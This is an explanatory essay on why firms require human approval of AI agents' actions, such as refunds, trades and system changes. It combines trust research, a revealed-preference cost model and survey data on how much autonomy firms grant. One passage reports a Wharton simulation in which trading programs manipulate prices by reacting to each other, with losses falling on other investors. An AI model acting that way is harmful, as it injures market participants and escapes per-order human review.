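# What firms' choices about keeping humans in the loop reveal about trust in AI

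## What keeping a human in the loop means and what the choice can reveal

Many firms that use artificial intelligence (AI) for office work still have an employee approve some of what it does before it takes effect. For example, a travel company's customer might fall ill, cancel a £2,000 holiday and ask for her money back. An AI system reads her message, looks up the booking, compares the doctor's note with the refund terms and drafts a decision to pay in full. The draft waits in a queue, and the company sends the money only after an employee opens the draft and clicks "approve".

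The employee's click costs the company wages and makes the customer wait longer, although the software could send the money on its own. A company could keep the click because it distrusts the AI or for quite different reasons, and from outside these look the same. To argue from *revealed distrust* is to infer distrust of AI from a firm's decision to keep and pay for human control. The inference is sometimes right, and it relies on the people who run the system every day, and who lose money when it errs, preferring to pay for a second look.

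### The refund under different arrangements

The travel company's system is an *agent*, an AI system that can take actions through tools, such as sending messages, running code or making payments. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses a similar definition. It includes systems that use a language model to control a whole workflow and choose tools along the way, but not chatbots that only answer questions. The guide gives refund approval as an example of a job that suits an agent, because refunds depend on exceptions and context that fixed rules handle badly.

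An agent may need approval for some of the actions it is able to take. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls what an agent can do its action-space, which depends on its tools and permissions. An agent's *autonomy* is the range of actions it may take without a person's approval for each. The refund agent has a fairly wide action-space because it has a tool that moves money, but its autonomy is narrow because it must wait for approval before using that tool.

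The place where it stops is the *approval step*, the point in a process at which the AI must wait for a person's consent. In software this is a literal pause. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a manual for developers, shows one for a tool that cancels customers' orders. The developer marks the tool as needing approval. The model can still conclude that an order ought to go, but the run halts until somebody approves or rejects the cancellation. (The manual also allows a written policy to give the answer in place of a person. A rule that waves through every refund under £50 is just one more automatic check, and no human is involved.)

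With the approval step in place, the company has a *human in the loop*, meaning a person who must approve or make the decision before it takes effect. People often use the phrase much more loosely. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) found technology companies applying it to people who give a chatbot its instructions, people who take over at key moments, and people who check finished work. Only the narrow sense is much help in judging trust, because a person who types the request and has no further involvement controls very little.

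Suppose the company removes the approval step and the agent pays refunds by itself. An employee might still watch the payments on a screen and be able to stop one or suspend the agent. This arrangement, in which the AI acts on its own while a person watches and can step in, is called a *human on the loop*. Alternatively, the company might use after-the-fact review, in which nobody watches the payments, but an auditor pulls 200 refunds at the end of each month and checks them against the terms. This review can show that the agent has been misreading doctors' notes and lead to a fix, but the company will have paid those 200 refunds weeks earlier.

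Timing matters here because a sent payment is an *irreversible action*, which nobody can undo except at great cost, if at all. A person on the loop helps only if she steps in before the bank transfer goes through. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) puts most weight on oversight while a system is running, because a person can still intervene then before the output affects anyone's life.

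Real deployments mix these arrangements. IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement, from most to least. In the first, a person approves every action, which for the refund would include opening the booking record. In the second, a person approves significant steps, such as any payment, and in the third, only critical ones, such as payments above a set amount. In the fourth, a person observes and perhaps audits later. The same document describes CodeBuddy, a programming agent that engineers at the Chinese company Tencent use. By default, CodeBuddy can read files without permission but needs permission to edit them. Permission to edit lapses at the end of the session, while permission to run a given command can be permanent for that project. Whether Tencent keeps a human in the loop therefore depends on the action.

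Firms also move from one arrangement to another. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the consultancy Cognizant, describes how his company does this. At first, people sign off on any transaction an agent initiates, using criteria such as legal review, regulation or ethics. As the company comes to trust the system more, it lets agents act alone and calls a person in when a flag is raised, sometimes by another agent. Approval steps are still only a partial gauge of trust, because Hodjat's criteria for sign-off are legal and ethical, and a better model does not remove the need for legal review.

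### Trust is one thing and reliance another

Researchers on trust ran into this problem long before AI agents existed. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. They distinguished this willingness from actually taking a risk. In their model, a person takes a risk only if her trust is greater than the risk she perceives. A supervisor might hand an employee a small account but keep a large one for herself because more is at stake, even though she trusts the employee just as much in both cases.

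People can also act as if they trust someone when they do not. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee who cooperates with a colleague she does not trust at all, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal.

Mayer and colleagues wrote about trust in people, who seem to act of their own will. Lee and See extended the idea to machines in *Trust in automation* (2004). In their account, beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, so trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because she lacks the time to switch it on, or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. *Trust Us*, a later paper, combines the two classic definitions by treating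 trust as an intention that results when a person weighs trust as an attitude against perceived risk.

For a firm, *trust* can be defined more simply as the belief that an AI system will do a task well enough to be left to do it. *Reliance* is what the firm lets the system do, whatever it believes. Lee and See would object that belief is only the basis of trust. That is fair for a pilot or a machine operator, but a company has no feelings beyond those of its managers, and the belief is the part somebody could measure, as an expected error rate.

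The travel company might think its agent reads refund terms better than its staff do, but keep the human approval click because its insurer insists on it. A rival might have serious doubts about the same agent but let it pay refunds without approval because it cannot find enough staff in August. Ranking the two companies by how much they rely on the agent would put the one that trusts it less first.

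### What economists can and cannot read from a choice

*Revealed preference* means inferring what people want or believe from what they choose, without asking them. The economist Paul Samuelson set out the method in 1938. In his account, an observer watches one shopper fill a basket repeatedly as prices and her income change. If she buys tea on a day when she could equally have afforded coffee, the observer learns something about her taste. After enough such days, the observer can narrow down what she could consistently buy at prices not yet tried.

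The shopper knows what tea tastes like, but a firm that hands refunds to an agent does not know how many the agent will get wrong. The firm's choice therefore depends on what it expects as well as on what it wants. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) shows that when people choose under uncertainty, many combinations of preferences and expectations can produce the same choice, so an economist who wants to infer one from the choice has to assume the other.

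Manski's example is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers to share a sum of money with a responder, who can accept the split or refuse it, in which case both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence of a taste for fairness. Manski imagined six proposers, three who want only their own payoff and three who care equally about both players' payoffs. Within each group, the proposers differ in how they expect the chance of acceptance to rise with the offer. A selfish proposer who thinks that even an offer of nothing has a 50 per cent chance, rising to certainty at an even split, does best by offering a quarter. An equally selfish one who expects the chance to rise from zero to certainty at an even split offers half. Four of the six offer an even split, two of them selfish and two fair-minded, so somebody who sees only that offer cannot tell which motive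 was behind it.

A wrong assumption about people's expectations can lead to a wrong explanation of their choices, rather than just an uncertain one. *Adolescent Econometricians* (Manski, 1993), on why young people stay in education, considers students who ignore their own ability when they estimate what a degree will earn them. A researcher who assumes they take ability into account may conclude from their choices that they don't care about earnings, when they do care but have a different forecast. Analysts can easily make the same mistake about firms. An analyst who knows that this year's agent makes one error per thousand refunds may assume the company knows it too, and conclude that the approval step is there for legal reasons, when the company may still be relying on last year's trial.

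The philosopher Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, went further and argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. In his view, its defenders had turned a reasonable wish for testable theories into a mistaken ban on mentioning what people think. For the approval step, the milder conclusion that a firm's choice is evidence, but should be read alongside other evidence, is enough.

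### The price of a reviewer

A simple model makes the problem exact. Let *p* be the share of refund decisions the AI gets wrong and *L* the firm's loss from each error. Let *c* be the share of errors that the reviewer catches. Without a reviewer the firm expects to lose *p·L* on each refund. With one it loses only on the errors she misses, so the review saves it *c·p·L*. Add *B*, the legal or reputational benefit of having a named person decide, which includes any protection from *liability*, the legal duty to pay for or answer for harm. Against all this stands *h*, the cost of the review, including the delay. The firm keeps the reviewer when

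*c·p·L + B > h*

Suppose a wrong refund costs the travel company £2,000, its reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors, and each review costs £4. If the AI gets 1 per cent of refunds wrong and having a named person brings no other benefit (*B* is zero), each review is worth 0.6 × 0.01 × £2,000, or £12, so the company keeps it. If the error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, the review is worth £1.20 and the company drops it unless *B* is more than £2.80. If *B* is zero, the break-even error rate is one in 300.

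| Error rate the firm expects | Loss the review prevents, per refund | Choice if *B* = £0 | Choice if *B* = £3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £12.00 | keeps the reviewer | keeps the reviewer |
| 0.1% | £1.20 | drops the reviewer | keeps the reviewer |

Three of the four firms in the table keep the reviewer. One distrusts the AI and has no legal worry, another trusts it but wants a person accountable for the decision, and the third has both motives. An outsider who learns only that a firm has kept its approval step can therefore rule out just one of the four cases. This is the same problem Manski described, with refunds instead of dollar splits.

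The choice to drop a reviewer is much more informative than the choice to keep one. On these figures, a firm that removes the click must expect fewer than one error in 300 and value the named person at less than £4. Keeping the click shows only that at least one of the two terms is large. The approval steps that firms have given up may therefore be better evidence about trust than the ones they have kept, provided the reviewer really was catching errors. If she caught only one in ten, the firm could rationally drop her while expecting an error rate of nearly 2 per cent.

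Samuelson's remedy was to watch the same chooser at many prices, and here the price is *h*. If wages rise and each review costs more, the company will keep its reviewer until the cost exceeds what she is worth to it. The cost at which it drops her reveals that total worth, but not how much of it comes from the errors the company expects and how much from *B*. A firm that expects 1 per cent errors and sets *B* at zero stops using a reviewer once a review costs more than £12, and so does a firm that expects 0.1 per cent errors and sets *B* at £10.80.

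Varying the stakes helps more, because the size of the refund changes *L* but may leave *B* roughly unchanged. With a 1 per cent error rate and no other benefit, review pays for itself only on refunds above about £670. A company that checks large refunds and lets small ones through is behaving as if prevented losses matter to it. If it also makes an employee approve a £20 refund, it can hardly be doing so to protect the £20, because that review would cost £4 and save only £1.20 on average even if the AI got one decision in ten wrong.

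Merchants seem to consider the size of a refund. In a Shopify forum post, *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, the developer of a refund agent asked what would make shop owners comfortable with removing manual approval. The developer's own list had a hard cap on each refund, an automatic pause after a run of errors, and a receipt for every action for later audits. The cap and the pause limit losses, and the receipts help the shop answer for a refund afterwards. One post proves little, but the developer evidently expected to have to replace more than one function of manual approval.

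Official guidance also tends to combine the two motives. OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool by whether it can change data, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. These factors mostly concern *L*. IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions, including payments, and for actions that may trigger liability. A holiday refund could easily qualify on both counts. When an action carries both high losses and high liability, the presence of a human does not help to separate the two motives.

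The model ignores good refunds that a reviewer wrongly blocks, although one could add their cost to *h*. It also leaves out *external harm*, the harm from the firm's decision that falls on others and that the firm does not pay for. And it uses averages, which can mislead where one error could be ruinous. Suppose an agent that changes a live computer system makes a £10 million mistake once in a million actions. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of such mistakes is worth £6 per action, more than the £4 she costs, even with *B* at zero. So a firm that keeps a human reviewer despite a tiny error rate is not necessarily thinking about blame.

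The more direct solution is the one Manski recommends for households, which is to ask people for their expectations as probabilities. An observer could ask the company how many of the next thousand refunds it expects the agent to get wrong. If the company truthfully answers one, and still pays £4 for each review, then on the figures above *B* must be at least £2.80. A puzzle in *Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences* has the same logic. After six heads in a row, a man chooses to receive blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, he chooses the reverse. These choices are baffling until an observer learns that he thinks a run of one side makes the other "due". The observer can then tell that he prefers blueberries, because he always assigns them to the outcome he thinks is more likely.

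Surveys can also ask what people would do in cases that have not arisen. Meango, Henry and Mourifie (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences*, propose a way to use such hypothetical choices to correct estimates drawn from actual ones. A survey could ask a manager at the travel company whether it would keep the click if errors fell to one in ten thousand. Her answer would provide information that the click does not, although she bears no consequences for it and may prefer a reason that sounds responsible to one that sounds timid.

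Four explanations for the click are worth testing. Firms may doubt that the AI is reliable enough. George Lee of Goldman Sachs gave Axios this reason for the bank's human "checkers", saying that the technology is probabilistic. Firms may also need someone to answer for the outcome however rarely the AI errs, in which case *B* is the main reason for the review and a lower *p* changes little. They may be more cautious than the technology warrants because they rely on an estimate of the error rate that is out of date or too high. This leaves a *deployment overhang*, a gap between the autonomy a system could handle and the autonomy its users grant it. Finally, the approval may be *nominal oversight*, which exists on paper but seldom changes an outcome. In that case *c* is close to zero, either because the reviewer has no time or authority to refuse or because of *automation bias*, the tendency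 to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

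## Which tasks firms keep under human control

The travel company is invented, but regulators, research groups and software vendors have asked real firms what they let AI do. Firms generally let AI advise on almost anything and act on routine internal work, but few let an agent make trades, send payments or decide a customer's case. The surveys differ much more on how many firms behave this way, and in one of them, firms automate tasks involving money the most.

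### What British financial firms report

The most detailed figures come from Britain. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers, published a report on their fourth survey of AI, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies sent 196 responses, and 105 firms completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for those 105 firms by level of autonomy. The numbers of firms in the last column are calculated from the percentages.

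| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within rules set in advance | 46% | 48 |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little live human involvement | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to 150 per cent because one firm can run several agents with different powers. A bank might have one agent that only summarises loan files and another that closes routine support tickets.

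The middle of the table is more informative than the 2 per cent that press coverage led with, which is about two firms. An agent that needs approval for certain actions presumably takes the others without it, so at least 22 per cent of these firms let an agent do something without a person's consent. An agent that acts within rules set in advance may also act without approval. The travel company's agent would belong in that row if it could pay any refund under £50 but no larger ones. If no firm appears in more than one of the bottom three rows, as many as 70 per cent let agents take some actions unapproved. The true figure could be anywhere between 22 and 70 per cent.

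The firms most often used agents for coding and office productivity. Sixteen per cent used them for automated customer communications, and 34 per cent either did so or planned to within the coming year. Even with plans included, the share was at most 9 per cent each for executing trades, initiating payments and approving customer outcomes. Because the same firms answered about all of these tasks, differences in caution between firms cannot explain the gap, which makes it the best single piece of evidence that the task itself matters.

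The 9 per cent is the share of firms that expect to use an agent for the job at all, with or without human approval. So most of these firms keep agents out of the job altogether, which is stricter than adding an approval step. The job may still be automated in other ways. Computers have executed trades by fixed rules for decades, and a bank with software that already pays its suppliers on time may see no reason to replace it with an agent.

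The sample is also small and was not drawn at random. Even in a random sample of 105 firms, finding two with broadly autonomous agents would be compatible with a true share of between less than 1 per cent and nearly 7 per cent. Firms that finish a long questionnaire about AI are probably more interested in AI than those that stop halfway. The regulators present the results as evidence about the firms that took part.

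The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covered 118 firms and also put fully autonomous decision-making at 2 per cent, but the matching figures do not show that autonomy stood still for two years. The 2024 figure was a share of all the AI uses that firms reported, so it cannot be compared directly with a share of firms. A large international bank typically had 49 uses of AI. If one of them ran entirely by itself, about 2 per cent of that bank's uses would be autonomous, but in a count of firms the bank would count as one firm with an autonomous system. Most of the uses reported in 2024 also had nothing to do with agents. The most common type of model, at 32 per cent of uses, was gradient boosting, a statistical method for making predictions from data.

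In the 2024 edition, 55 per cent of the AI uses involved some degree of automated decision-making, and about a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, with people overseeing critical or ambiguous decisions.

### Moving money

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, some of the largest financial firms, do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the Financial Times. The article also describes a simulation by researchers at the Wharton business school, in which trading programs that never communicated could still manipulate prices by repeatedly responding to each other's moves. Other investors would bear the losses, and an employee who approves one bank's orders one at a time would have little chance of noticing the manipulation.

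By contrast, a survey reported by S&P Global's 451 Research group found that organisations automated financial transactions from end to end more than any other type of decision (Roy, 2026). The survey was about "decision optimisation", in which mathematical models choose the best action within limits such as a budget. Twenty-two per cent of organisations had such a system running with minimal or no routine human involvement, but 36 per cent automated financial transactions from end to end, followed by financial planning and analysis at 33 per cent and asset valuation at 31 per cent.

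Roy gives no sample size, and the 22 and 36 per cent can hardly be shares of the same group, because a firm that automates its transactions from end to end has a fully automated system. The 36 per cent may be a share of only the 46 per cent of organisations that use AI for such decisions. If so, it equals about 17 per cent of the whole sample, still nearly twice the British ceiling of 9 per cent.

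The rest of the difference probably comes from what the two surveys count as moving money. One decision Roy considers safe to automate is approving an expense claim below a set amount. That decision depends on a number, and the firm can correct a mistake afterwards. The British survey asked about agents doing jobs like executing trades, where a mistake may be expensive before anyone notices it. A company could easily automate its expense claims and ban its agents from trading, which would be consistent with both surveys.

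American managers also seem fairly relaxed about letting AI approve small sums. *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work* (Gillespie, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey by the research company Centiment for Zapier, which sells office automation software. The 518 respondents were US directors, vice-presidents and top executives at companies with at least 100 employees and a formal AI policy. Sixty per cent would be comfortable with AI approving a budget line under $1,000 without notifying them first. At least for sums below $1,000, this figure contradicts Gillespie's conclusion that most executives want a human involved when AI handles the budget.

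Fifty-two per cent of the same executives said their companies' approval requirements depend on whether an action can be undone, and 49 per cent said they depend on dollar value or business impact. In the refund arithmetic, both affect *L*, the loss from an error. The most common criterion, cited by 66 per cent, was regulatory or compliance requirements, which mostly affect *B*, the benefit of having a named person decide. Many companies evidently use several criteria, so a payment may need approval for reasons unrelated to its size.

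### Deciding about customers and talking to them

The British 9 per cent ceiling applies to decisions about customer outcomes, such as whether to approve a loan. Insurers routinely make similar decisions, and regulators on both sides of the Atlantic have surveyed these firms.

EIOPA, the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). They account for an estimated 80 per cent of EU premiums, according to iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026). Nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, but most were still testing whether it could work. Mitton and Smith's summary for the law firm RPC, *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (2026), reports that 64 per cent of the uses were internal. It describes keeping a human in the loop as a core principle for these insurers, who had limited appetite for AI agents, particularly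 in customer-facing work. The law firm DLA Piper notes that systems designed to support human decisions are common and that more autonomous ones are on the rise.

This is good evidence of what insurers use AI for but weaker evidence of who decides, because an insurer can follow the principle of keeping a human in the loop whether an employee signs every claim or only those the software flags.

In the United States, state insurance regulators work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Its *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) found that 62 per cent of the insurers surveyed had AI in production for claims adjudication, which means deciding whether to pay a medical bill. For prior authorisation, which means deciding before treatment whether the insurer will cover it, the figure was 29 per cent, the lowest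 of ten areas. One plausible reason is that an insurer can correct a wrongly refused bill by paying it later, while a patient wrongly refused authorisation may go without treatment.

The 62 per cent covers AI of every kind, in any role, so it is consistent with the British 9 per cent. It includes insurers whose software pays simple claims by itself and those whose software only sorts claims for staff. An earlier NAIC survey of 161 life insurers, all with at least $250 million in premiums in 2021, found both kinds of firm. InsuranceNewsNet's *58% of life insurers use artificial intelligence or are interested* reports that some used AI to "augment" their processes and others to "automate" tasks fully. They used it mainly in marketing and in underwriting, the work of deciding whom to insure and at what price. Roy also puts insurance claims and underwriting among the decisions that suit partial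 automation, because the data rarely capture everything that matters.

Firms are more willing to let AI communicate with customers than make decisions about them. In the British survey, the share of firms using or planning automated customer communications was almost four times the highest share for payments, trades or customer outcomes. In 2024, 36 per cent of firms expected to start using AI for customer support, including chatbots, within three years. Among Zapier's executives, 72 per cent would accept AI scheduling an external meeting without notifying them, and 61 per cent would accept it posting to the company's social media account.

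European insurers are more hesitant to use AI for customer-facing work, and their caution may be justified, because what an AI agent tells a customer can amount to a decision. If the agent tells a customer that her policy does not cover flood damage and she never files a claim, it has in effect turned her down, and no approval step for claims would catch it.

### Live systems and sensitive data

Programmers and system administrators see directly what AI agents are allowed to change. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with 1,100 responses from developers and technology professionals in 177 countries. Sixty per cent said that agents cannot make unapproved system changes, and 63 per cent said they rarely or never let agents complete tasks without human intervention.

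The figure on system changes is more useful here because it describes a limit on the agent, while the other describes the respondent's habits. "Intervention" can also include a programmer stopping an agent halfway to correct a misunderstanding, even if the agent never had to wait for consent. The 60 per cent figure does not imply that agents are unrestricted everywhere else, because only 59 per cent of respondents used agents at work, and some of the others may not know what their company's agents can do.

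Firms commonly require human approval before an agent changes a live system. In the AI Engineering Survey of 2026, 90 per cent of respondents let agents write data, but 65 per cent did so only with a human involved. Tencent's CodeBuddy works similarly. Some changes can still go ahead without approval. Roy lists server scaling among the decisions that are safe to automate, presumably because a company can easily switch off an extra server.

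Large goods companies stop agents much earlier. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey by PYMNTS's own research arm of 60 senior technology executives at US firms with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Every wholesaler, 90 per cent of retailers and 85 per cent of construction firms limited agents to look-up access, which lets an agent retrieve information but not act on it. No firm fully allowed autonomous action, and the only firms that let agents act at all, 5 per cent of retailers, required human approval. The percentages are all consistent with groups of 20 firms, in which case the 5 per cent would be a single retailer.

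The wholesalers used AI for 35 of the 75 tasks in the survey, and three-quarters of them used it to write contracts and proposals. They were also the most likely to name semi-autonomous AI as their goal for the next five years. But they had not used agents for any task. Programmers may be more willing to use them partly because programming tools keep old versions, so a bad change to code is often easy to undo, whereas a wholesaler that orders 10,000 unwanted pallets has to store them.

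Read-only access is much less reassuring when the data are sensitive. The agent may still read a customer's medical history and repeat it to the wrong employee. To prevent this, a firm has to restrict what the agent can see, since an approval step before the agent acts may come too late.

The surveys give little evidence of how often firms restrict AI over privacy or security. In Stack Overflow's, 77 per cent of respondents had concerns about security and data privacy, but that does not show how many restricted AI as a result. Fifteen per cent of the construction firms in PYMNTS's survey, probably three companies, gave agents no access at all, and their reason may have had nothing to do with privacy. Roy notes that a company's own privacy and security rules can prevent automated decisions, particularly if it is subject to audits and strict operational controls. On the other hand, 79 per cent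 of executives in Zapier's survey were comfortable with AI updating a customer record without telling them first, and customer records are full of personal data. Firms may have strict rules for a few kinds of data, such as health records, and loose ones for the rest, but none of these surveys separates the two.

### Routine internal work

Firms give AI the most freedom in internal work where mistakes do little harm. Zapier's executives were happiest to leave customer-record updates to AI. Coding and productivity agents were the most common among British financial firms, and most of the European insurers' uses of AI were internal.

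Insurers draw a similar line when asked directly. Beinsure's *83% of insurers back AI for repeatable work, 75% demand controls* (2026) reports that 83 per cent of insurers supported AI for repeatable work and 75 per cent demanded models that were specific to insurance or came with controls. The research company ISG did this work for mea Platform, an AI vendor with an interest in insurers wanting specialised products. Intelligent Insurer's *Only 6% of insurers trust general-purpose AI for high-consequence decisions* states its finding on riskier work in its headline. Both findings are about insurers' opinions, which may not match what their AI agents do today.

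AI is widely used for internal work, but people still check it. Coding is probably the job that agents do most, yet most of Stack Overflow's respondents rarely let an agent finish a task alone. When the stakes are low, the check can be lighter or come later without much risk. A programmer can look over a finished change before it goes live, and a sales manager can correct a wrong phone number when she notices it.

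### Why the totals differ so much

Much of the disagreement between these surveys comes from their wording. Suppose the travel company handles 4,000 refunds a month and its agent takes four actions for each: it opens the booking, checks the doctor's note, drafts a decision and pays. No one approves these actions, but an auditor checks 200 refunds at the end of the month. The company can truthfully tell a survey that a human validates the AI's outputs, but not that a human approves each action, which would take 16,000 approvals a month. If the company restored the click before payment, it would have a human in the loop for every refund, but it still couldn't say that a human approves each action, because the other three would go ahead without approval.

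The Zapier survey shows the same effect within one group of respondents. Twenty-six per cent said that people at their company approve every AI action that is feasible to review by hand, and 29 per cent said that people approve most actions. Another 30 per cent let AI work alone on most tasks and step in only when the stakes are high, and 15 per cent had no human approval at all. These answers support both the claim that 85 per cent of companies have some human approval or oversight, which counts the first three groups, and Gillespie's headline figure of 45 per cent, which combines the last two.

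Surveys of financial firms differ even more. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found that 93 per cent of financial firms with agents give them autonomy, CIO Dive reports. A few months later, only 2 per cent of the British firms had agents with broad autonomy. Both results can be true if an agent that files a document without asking has "autonomy" in one survey but falls short of "broad autonomy" in the other. Nearly six in ten of the British firms with agents had at least one that could carry out actions within set rules, and a generous definition would count all of these firms as giving agents autonomy.

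Even the share of firms that have agents depends on the question. It was 80 per cent among full respondents to the British survey and 62 per cent in the Cloud Security Alliance's. Burges Salmon, a law firm, describes a global survey in which more than half of financial firms were experimenting with agents but only about 21 per cent had got beyond a pilot. Burges Salmon thinks that 21 per cent were mostly financial technology companies, which can hand well-defined, repeatable tasks to agents because their products have regulatory rules and risk limits built in. Such companies are likely to have more agents and more autonomous ones, so a survey that includes many of them will make the whole sector look less cautious.

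### What firms say and what they do

A stated policy is also weaker evidence than observed behaviour, because a firm can say in a survey that humans approve most AI actions without spending any staff time on approvals. The executive who answers may not know whether reviewers spend that time. According to the headline of another Zapier article, 79 per cent of executives say that employees work around their company's AI policies. If they are right, many of the policies that executives describe in surveys are stricter than actual practice.

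Some answers are partly hypothetical. PYMNTS writes that firms "limit" agents to look-up access, but also that all the wholesalers "would grant" look-up access only. An executive who has never installed an agent can say what access she would grant, and she may well change her mind when a supplier offers her one that reorders stock. Similarly, Zapier's questions about individual tasks measure what an executive would be comfortable with, while the company's rules may be tighter or looser. Forty-nine per cent of the executives personally trusted AI to make most decisions without human review, yet 55 per cent worked at companies where people approve most or all of its actions. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least a few executives almost certainly trust AI more than their companies rely on it.

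Firms probably also report more human control when their supervisor is asking. The Bank of England, the FCA and EIOPA supervise the firms they survey, and those firms can guess which answer a supervisor would like. EIOPA's chair, Petra Hielkema, publicly welcomed insurers' gradual expansion of AI "with strong human oversight", according to GRC Report's *EIOPA Survey Highlights Rapid but Measured Generative AI Adoption*. Vendors have a commercial interest. Zapier sells a feature that pauses a workflow until a person approves the next step, and Gillespie's article recommends using it selectively. The article also claims that companies that approve every feasible action get no better output than those that intervene only on high-stakes work, but it gives no measure of output quality for either group.

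Zapier's survey left out companies without a formal AI policy, and those companies may well have fewer approval steps. The share of all American companies with no human approval could therefore be higher than the survey's 15 per cent.

A single survey also cannot show what caused what. Thirty-eight per cent of the executives Zapier surveyed said that using AI without human review had already harmed their company, most often because staff had to spend significant time correcting or redoing work. Of the executives whose companies had run into problems with AI, 49 per cent thought their workplace had too much oversight of it, compared with 9 per cent of the rest. The failures may have led to new rules that managers now resent. Companies with heavy oversight may instead notice more failures, or companies that use AI a lot may have both more failures and more rules. Separating these explanations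 would require observing the same companies repeatedly.

The best evidence would come from software that pauses for approval, which can record how often it pauses, how long reviewers take and how often they refuse. Such records, like the usage data Anthropic publishes about its own products, show what people let an AI do in practice. But they usually cover only one supplier's customers, and they can miss checks made elsewhere, such as a colleague reading the code the next morning. Surveys are still the main source for most of the tasks in this section, and the strength of the evidence varies a lot between tasks.

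| Type of task | How firmly firms keep it | Main evidence | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading and payments | Firmly for trades and large payments, loosely for small sums under fixed rules | At most 9% of British financial firms expect to use agents; 36% of organisations in S&P Global's survey automate financial transactions | Fair for British finance, poor elsewhere because the surveys conflict |
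| Deciding a customer's case | Firmly where agents are concerned, unclear for older kinds of AI | The same 9% ceiling; AI in production at 62% for US health insurance claims and 29% for prior authorisation | Fair on where firms use AI, poor on who makes the decision |
| Talking to customers | Moderately, and less than before | 34% of British financial firms have or plan automated communications; European insurers are reluctant | Fair |
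| Changing live systems | Fairly firmly, often with an approval step | 60% of technology workers say agents cannot make unapproved changes | Fair, though it depends on workers' own reports |
| Handling sensitive data | Unclear, and more a matter of access than approval | Widespread privacy concerns, but 79% of US executives accept unannounced updates to customer records | Poor, because the evidence is indirect |
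| Low-stakes internal work | Loosely | Coding and productivity agents are the most common in British finance; 64% of European insurers' uses are internal | Good on use, fair on autonomy |

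## The view that firms keep people because AI is not reliable enough

The simplest explanation for these approval steps is that AI still makes too many mistakes. On this view, the error rate *p* in the refund arithmetic is high enough to justify the reviewer even if *B*, the benefit of having a named person decide, is zero.

The view's main strength is that firms know things outsiders don't. The travel company sees that its agent paid a refund twice and misread a doctor's note, and no public test covers either mistake. It also pays for those mistakes, so it has good reason to judge the agent's reliability accurately. The surveys fit this view. Firms keep the tightest control over trades and payments, where mistakes are expensive, and many of the executives Zapier surveyed had already seen unreviewed AI cause harm.

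### What the people who build agents report

The engineers who built a system should know why it stops and waits for a person, though an executive may not. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. The main survey results come from 86 responses about agents in full production or in a pilot. The interviewed teams' agents did tasks that ranged from processing insurance claims to speeding up database queries, and 15 of the 20 teams worked at mature or late-stage organisations. The researchers recruited respondents at agent conferences, through an online course and through their own contacts. The sample probably leaves out firms that tried agents and gave up, which may be the firms that trust AI least.

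Sixty respondents said how many steps their agent can take before it needs input from a user. For 47 per cent the limit was four or fewer, and for 68 per cent it was ten or fewer. The limits were looser when the researchers included prototypes and research systems, so teams seem to tighten control as an agent approaches real use. Each pause for a person takes staff time, even though 80 per cent of respondents with deployed agents wanted higher productivity and 72 per cent wanted to save staff hours. But "input" can mean supplying a missing date as well as giving consent, and interviewees said they also limited steps to keep response times down.

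The paper's abstract also gives a figure of 74 per cent for reliance on human evaluation, which is about 23 of the 31 people who answered the question. They were asked which methods gave them confidence that their system consistently produced high-quality output, and they could choose several. One of the human methods was red teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, so the figure may include teams where nobody approves the agent's daily work. About half of the 31 also used a second language model to judge the first one's output.

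The interviews show more clearly who does what. One team built an agent that diagnoses faults in live computer systems. It can read the systems but not change them, so it writes a bug report and proposes a plan, which engineers carry out. Another team's agent helps with software development from start to finish, and it too recommends fixes to live systems for engineers to carry out. Six of the 20 teams restricted their agents to read-only access.

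Only one team let its agent explore without a fixed sequence of tasks. The agent moves old code to a new version of a data-processing program. It works in a copy of the real system, where software tests every change before it can go live. By contrast, a team whose agent helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment learns of mistakes late, through financial losses or delays for patients. That team has a second model score its confidence in each answer, and experts see the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the rest.

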